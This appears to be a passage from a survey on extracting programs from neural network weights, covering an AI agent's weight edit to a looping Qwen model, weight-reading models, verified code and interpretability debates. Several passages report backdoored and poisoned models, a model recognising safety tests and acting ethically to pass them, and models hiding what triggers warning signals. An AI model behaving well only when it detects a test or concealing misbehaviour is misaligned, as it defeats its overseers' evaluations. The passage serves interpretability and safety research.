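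*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five models on 42 tasks of this kind, giving them Python for analysis but strictly limiting their ability to run the networks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on reading tasks, such as locating copying heads, and 0.86 on writing networks from scratch. No model's repairs to language models came close to the best known ones. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing at telling impossible edits from merely difficult ones. In all 10 runs of an auditing test by Goworek and colleagues, Astra picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger.

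### The edit to Qwen

Takehi and colleagues' most widely reported result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba that often repeats the same lines until it reaches its length limit. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached that limit. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and test its changes on practice problems. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the most successful attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to a service outage, and involved 80 Python runs.

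Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair reasoning normally and the other looping. It averaged the residual stream over each group and took the difference as the "loop direction", **u**. Each MLP ends with a matrix whose columns are the vectors it can add to the stream. Astra changed a column **w** like this:

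**w** → **w** − *α*(**u** · **w**)**u**

Suppose **u** is (1, 0) and **w** is (2, 3). Setting *α* to 1 changes the column to (0, 3), which no longer pushes the model towards looping, while setting it to 6 gives (−10, 3), which pushes the model away from looping. Astra settled on *α* = 6 for 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

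Finding the direction took about 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and the strength took about eight hours of trial and error. Barry then replaced the trial and error with linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. If *vⱼ* is the amount of **u** added to column *j*, and *hⱼ* is that column's activity at some token, the edit moves the stream along **u** by the sum of *vⱼhⱼ*. Barry required this sum to be clearly negative at looping tokens and close to zero at productive ones, penalized violations, and looked for the solution with the smallest total change. Each calculation took about a minute.

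| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with an automatically found direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

Barry's linear program used Astra's choice of layers, so it replaced only part of the investigation. But it shows that most of the search was a routine optimisation problem. Goedecke likewise argues that a competent researcher would have followed the same steps, which resemble a common way of steering language models.

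The improvement is real and also appears in Barry's own measurements. It happens because the model stops looping, as Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit by Carlos Toledo, who ran the unedited Qwen with its reasoning mode off and the maker's recommended settings. The model scored 44 per cent on MATH-500, but the different settings prevent a direct comparison with Astra's edit.

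The edit is relevant to decompilation because it shows that an agent can find one useful direction in a trained language model and change it with a predictable effect. It doesn't explain why the model starts to loop or how the model solves a mathematics problem, and Astra could make the edit without those explanations.

### Weight Oracles

Unlike Astra, which is a general-purpose model, the language model in *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, October 2026) was trained specifically to read weights. They started from Qwen 2.5 3B and gave it the weights of small one-layer transformers that sort short token sequences into ten classes. The language model receives each row of a weight matrix as a special token, with a label for the matrix it came from. Its first task was to predict the small transformer's output. They kept generating new transformers during training, so memorising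 particular weights did not help.

The model first learned to multiply a row of weights by a vector. Its accuracy stayed near chance for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92 per cent, much like grokking in modular addition. But when it had to compute a whole MLP in one pass, accuracy stalled at 45 per cent. The model was not using the MLP's weights, because the vector already in the residual stream was enough to predict the right class 45 per cent of the time.

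They solved this by having the language model perform the five matrix multiplications in separate passes, while ordinary code applied the nonlinear steps and fed each result to the next stage. The model then predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99 per cent accuracy.

This shows that a language model can learn to read numbers from weights accurately, but the result is a simulation, not a decompiled program. Ordinary code could do the same multiplications exactly, and the researchers chose the order of the steps. A person who watched the simulation would learn what the transformer outputs on one input, which they could also learn by running it, but would still have no shorter description of the transformer's method.

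Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to answer questions about unusual features of the weights, and used the answers to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. The faults included in its training were all harmless. In tests with four kinds of backdoor, this version ranked a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one about 81 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 73 per cent when training started from the model that had learned to simulate transformers, so being able to calculate a network's outputs didn't generally help the model describe the network. The transformers tested all had only about 2,000 parameters. The number of weight tokens grows with the network, which makes the method impractical for networks with more than a few million parameters.

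### What automated labour could change

Neel Nanda, who led the reverse-engineering of modular addition, described Astra's results as surprisingly capable old-school interpretability research. Even if agents only repeat what a skilled person would do, they could make that work take much less human effort. For example, people still have to interpret most of the MLPs in the programs that Huang and colleagues' decompiler produces.

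An agent could study sample inputs for one of those MLPs, write a short function, and use the existing software to check whether the program still matches the network. It could repeat this hundreds of times, since a wrong guess wastes little compute. Agents could also test many ways of rearranging a network's inputs, and a model trained on a lot of mathematics might find one as useful as Nguyen's discrete logarithms.

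The automatic check is essential because Ahmed's results show that a model can easily give a familiar explanation that the weights don't support. Match accuracy alone won't catch every such mistake. The choice of agent may also matter, as it did for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's explanations of single weights.

AI agents could help distinguish networks that have no short program from networks that people haven't studied long enough. ARC's 432-parameter network, which its researchers only partly understand, would be a good test. If agents could explain the whole network well enough to predict its accuracy from the weights, that would show that the earlier explanation was incomplete partly because people hadn't put enough work into it.

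## The dispute over extending extraction to whole frontier models

People who argue about extracting programs from frontier models often have different goals. Some want a program for a single skill, such as addition. Others want a program that reproduces everything the model does, whether or not anyone can read it. The most ambitious goal is a readable program for the whole model. Success with a single skill is weak evidence that either whole-model goal is achievable.

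Code that runs the weights already reproduces a whole frontier model, so an extracted program is useful only if it is shorter, faster or easier to verify than the model itself. Huang and colleagues' exact translation would also reproduce the model, but in more lines than any computer could store.

### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro want a program for the whole model that a machine can verify. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose that powerful AI systems should run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. AI systems could write the code and the proof, but people would control the specification, and no AI would write the program that checks proofs. A checker can be simple even when proofs are very hard to find. The checker for MetaMath, a system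 for formal mathematics, has 300 lines of Python.

They suggest two ways to get the code. A model could write down its own knowledge, as a physicist turns a feel for falling objects into a formula. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so this approach might require human-level AI, and by then it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI with full access to the first one's weights could extract its algorithms and knowledge.

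Tegmark and Omohundro expect extraction to cause no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than other software only at learning. Training can use the effects of small weight changes to determine how to improve a network, while a search through Python programs has no such guide. They think ordinary software could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently once training is over.

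This argument assumes that training produces an algorithm separable from the weights. MIPS found one for binary addition. Nobody has a comparably short program for recognising handwritten digits, and the classifier that GPT-6 Astra wrote without seeing any images got only about half of them right. If a network's ability consists mostly of a huge number of learned values, equivalent software must contain much the same information and may be no easier to verify.

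A defender of the proposal can answer that nobody needs to understand the software, because the system is safe if the proof is valid and the specification is right, however long the code is. This is a good answer to the complaint that people can't follow a program with billions of lines, but a prover also needs structure to work with. When Gross and colleagues tried to prove that one-layer networks were accurate, the parts they couldn't explain made some of their guarantees useless. Rewriting the weights in another notation would leave an automatic prover with the same problem.

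Specifying what to prove is a separate difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are easy to define, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also want guarantees that an AI never lies or invents a biological weapon, but it is unclear how to define a lie precisely enough for a proof checker. One part of their plan doesn't depend on extraction. People could require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, at least where they can define "safe".

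### AI labour and the search for explanations

In 2023, when people did nearly all interpretability work by hand, Tegmark and Omohundro called for AI to automate it and for a large set of test networks trained on the output of known programs. AI agents can now do some interpretability work, so the lack of skilled researchers is a weaker objection to extracting algorithms from whole frontier models than it was then.

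More labour speeds up the search for a program but doesn't make the program shorter. If the shortest faithful program for a frontier model has a billion lines, a million agents might be able to write it, but no person could read it. People could ask an AI questions about the code, but they would have to trust its answers. AI labour therefore helps most with extracting single skills and producing machine-verified programs, and least with producing a readable program of the whole model.

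Paul Christiano hopes that a researcher, human or AI, won't have to work out each explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes giving GPT-5.6 simple mathematics problems. We can measure how often it is right by running it, but nobody can calculate that rate from how the model works. He compares this with other surprising results of computation, such as billiard balls that gather on one side of a simulated table. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all such surprises, and he thinks neural networks very likely have explanations too, though far more complex ones.

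His riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, finds the behaviours, so a similar search might find the explanations. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He is also cautious about relying on future AI labour, because AI systems may keep producing conceptual research that only looks good in the short term, and people may not be able to understand the results quickly enough to trust them.

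*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem that any such search has to choose what to explain. Suppose a model secretly plans to misbehave once it is deployed. The plan doesn't affect how well the model performs in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. The search would have to cover the plan without also covering every other quirk that doesn't affect performance. In a 2026 comment, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of these questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

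### Complex systems and short explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that looking for mechanisms is the wrong approach to large models. They describe such models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly. Scientists seldom understand these systems by starting from the parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following every molecule.

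A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short description were enough, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model to begin with. They quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

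The small models show that a network can be far larger than the program it runs, perhaps because learning requires the extra size. Tegmark and Omohundro would welcome the conclusion that a much smaller system could do the same job, since they expect verified code to be more efficient in some cases. But a three-line program can find the most frequent letter, and Hinton argues that probably no program that short can recognise a pedestrian.

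The kilobyte limit is also stricter than necessary. Engineers maintain software much too large to memorise by reading the part relevant to their question. A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Leo Gao, explains why this is harder with a neural network. To be certain of an answer about one part, a person would have to know that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could change it. Ordinary software limits which data each module can change, whereas every layer of a transformer writes to the same residual stream. An extracted program would therefore need boundaries between its parts, and evidence that the same boundaries hold in the model.

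Hendrycks and Hiscott are most persuasive about exceptions. A short description keeps the common patterns but loses rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. Small errors also add up over a long text. If a program picks the same next token as the model 99.9 per cent of the time, and the disagreements are independent, it will reproduce a 1,000-token answer exactly only 37 per cent of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless, but match accuracy doesn't show which ones. Huang and colleagues' 90 per cent threshold is reasonable for finding out how a network sorts numbers, but much too low for replacing a model that people rely on.

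They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. AI agents might shorten that work, but they wouldn't make a partial explanation complete.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty and then strengthening or weakening those patterns. Astra's edit to Qwen worked in a similar way. This approach can succeed without a program, and its success doesn't show that none exists.

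Huang and colleagues side with the critics on extracting algorithms from whole frontier models, although they think a language model may contain simple programs for particular tasks. Neither claim comes from an experiment. Their best evidence for the simple programs is that language models contain induction heads, which work like their seven-line copying program. But a language model also has to decide when copying is appropriate, and the seven-line program doesn't cover that.

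### Stored knowledge and loose regularities

A short program for a whole language model is unlikely because much of what the model learns from text is separate facts. A sorting program stays the same length however many lists it sorts, but a program that names capitals has to grow with each country it covers, because knowing the capital of Denmark doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Peru. If a model learned the answers to a million unrelated questions, each with 1,024 equally likely answers, recording each answer would take 10 bits. Any program that reproduced them all would therefore need at least 10 million bits on average, or 1.25 megabytes.

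A long program can still be easy to use if most of it is a lookup table, like a telephone directory. An extracted program could consist of a moderate amount of code and an enormous database, which people could check separately. Tegmark and Omohundro write about extracting knowledge as well as algorithms. Christiano's most ambitious goals for ARC likewise include separating what a model has learned about the world from the computation that uses it.

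Judgments such as whether a remark is sarcastic, or which of two synonyms sounds more natural, are harder to extract than facts or algorithms because they depend on many weak clues with many exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this with human intuition, since people often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next. Nikankin and colleagues found that even for arithmetic, which has exact rules, a language model combined thousands of partial rules. A faithful program for judging sarcasm might be an equally long list of weighted clues, whose total would be hard to predict even though a person could check any single clue.

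Decades of failed attempts to write rules for these abilities by hand make it improbable that they have short programs, though nobody has proved that no such programs exist, and a failed search can't prove it. This is a strong argument against a short, readable program for a whole language model, but a much weaker one against extracting a single skill that has exact rules.

### Partial, practical interpretability

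Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the change and recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measuring progress on concrete tasks. The team now tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

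The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual safety tests and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts. It worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activations into separate features, which the field had spent years developing. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded from this that interpretability researchers should demonstrate the value of their methods on tasks like this one.

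The team still considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach. Features overlap, sometimes across several layers, and existing methods for separating them leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts compensate, which hides the removed part's importance. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so even a perfect account of one pass through the network would cover only a small part of what they do. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed, and calls it "one bet among several".

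Gao, whose group trained the weight-sparse models, defends that bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger shows the program's whole state and can reveal wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He also expects a deep understanding of why a safety method works to be more useful for future models that differ from today's.

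Gao proposes to start by making a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and to use the lessons to make a readable GPT-2. As evidence of progress, he notes that a well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his group explains behaviours of similar complexity with about six neurons and attention channels. But he also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. The field is therefore far from full understanding, though it can keep measuring its progress for a long time yet.

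Other critics worry about the incentives that practical work creates. One commenter on Gao's post points out that if developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide whatever sets the signal off, whereas understanding the cause might let them fix it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that asking for a foreseeable benefit discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted where their work would lead. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, the field will keep the techniques that win and drop the ones that teach people how models work.

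The Google DeepMind post partly answers this last criticism by allowing tasks that test understanding. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and a second team tries to find it. Extracting a program for a single skill would fit the post's practical approach well if the program predicted something that simpler methods missed. That approach is less able to provide guarantees. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 revealed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, but it couldn't show that none remained.

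### From small models to frontier models

ARC thinks that researchers will probably have to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand models with billions. The warning is sensible, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Huang and colleagues reduced a four-layer network to three lines, while ARC can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Frontier models also differ from small models in what they learn and how they are built. Better tools or more work could overcome some of these differences, but others would remain an obstacle in principle, however good the tools were.

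| Difference | Small models in the main studies | Frontier models | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | One learned vector per position | Often encoded as rotations | Engineering |
| MLPs | One reading of the stream | Often multiply two readings | Engineering |
| Choice of MLP | The same for every token | Often a few "experts" per token | Engineering |
| Layers | Run once | May run repeatedly | Engineering |
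| Algorithm | Usually known to researchers | Mostly unknown | Engineering, with no guarantee of success |
| Number of tasks | One | Very many | Engineering for extraction, in principle for a short program |
| Right answer | Exactly defined | Often a matter of judgement | In principle |

Many current models encode positions by rotating each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Huang and colleagues' decompiler can't handle this encoding yet, but their method of multiplying out the scores would still work with a separate table for each distance.

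Gated MLPs multiply together two values computed from the residual stream. This would interfere with the decompiler's step of splitting an MLP into functions of single variables, because no sum *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) can equal *xy* for all inputs, even when *x* and *y* are bits. To give the right products for (0, 0) and (1, 1), *f*(0) + *f*(1) + *g*(0) + *g*(1) would have to equal 1, but for (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same sum would have to equal 0. Adding multiplication to the list of operations would solve this and could make some programs shorter.

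In a model with expert routing, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. A program can express this as an "if" statement. Pruning would be harder, because a slight change to the network can switch a token to a different expert.

Looped models pass their activations through the same layers several times. In a September 2026 article, Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times. The news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra also uses loops, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. A decompiler could treat 22 layers run twice as 44 layers, but the full translation would grow enormously. A language with loops, such as ALTA, could describe the repeated layers once. In some designs the number of passes varies by token, which would require a rule for when to stop.

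The resources needed to work at scale are also a large engineering problem. For example, GPT-2 Small was the only model in which Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once.

The search is much harder when the algorithm is not known in advance, as modular multiplication showed. Agents could try many more ideas than people can, but there is no general way to tell when they should stop looking.

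If a model had 1,000 separate skills, agents could try to extract them one at a time, but there would also be 499,500 pairs of skills that might interfere. More computing power would help with this work, but it couldn't make the finished program shorter than the amount of independent information in the model. A program for everything the model can do might therefore be too long for anyone to read.

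Better tools also can't define a right answer for tasks that lack one, such as giving advice or writing essays. A program that perfectly matched the model's output on these tasks would reproduce its biases and any hidden misbehaviour, and developers would still have to decide what to change.
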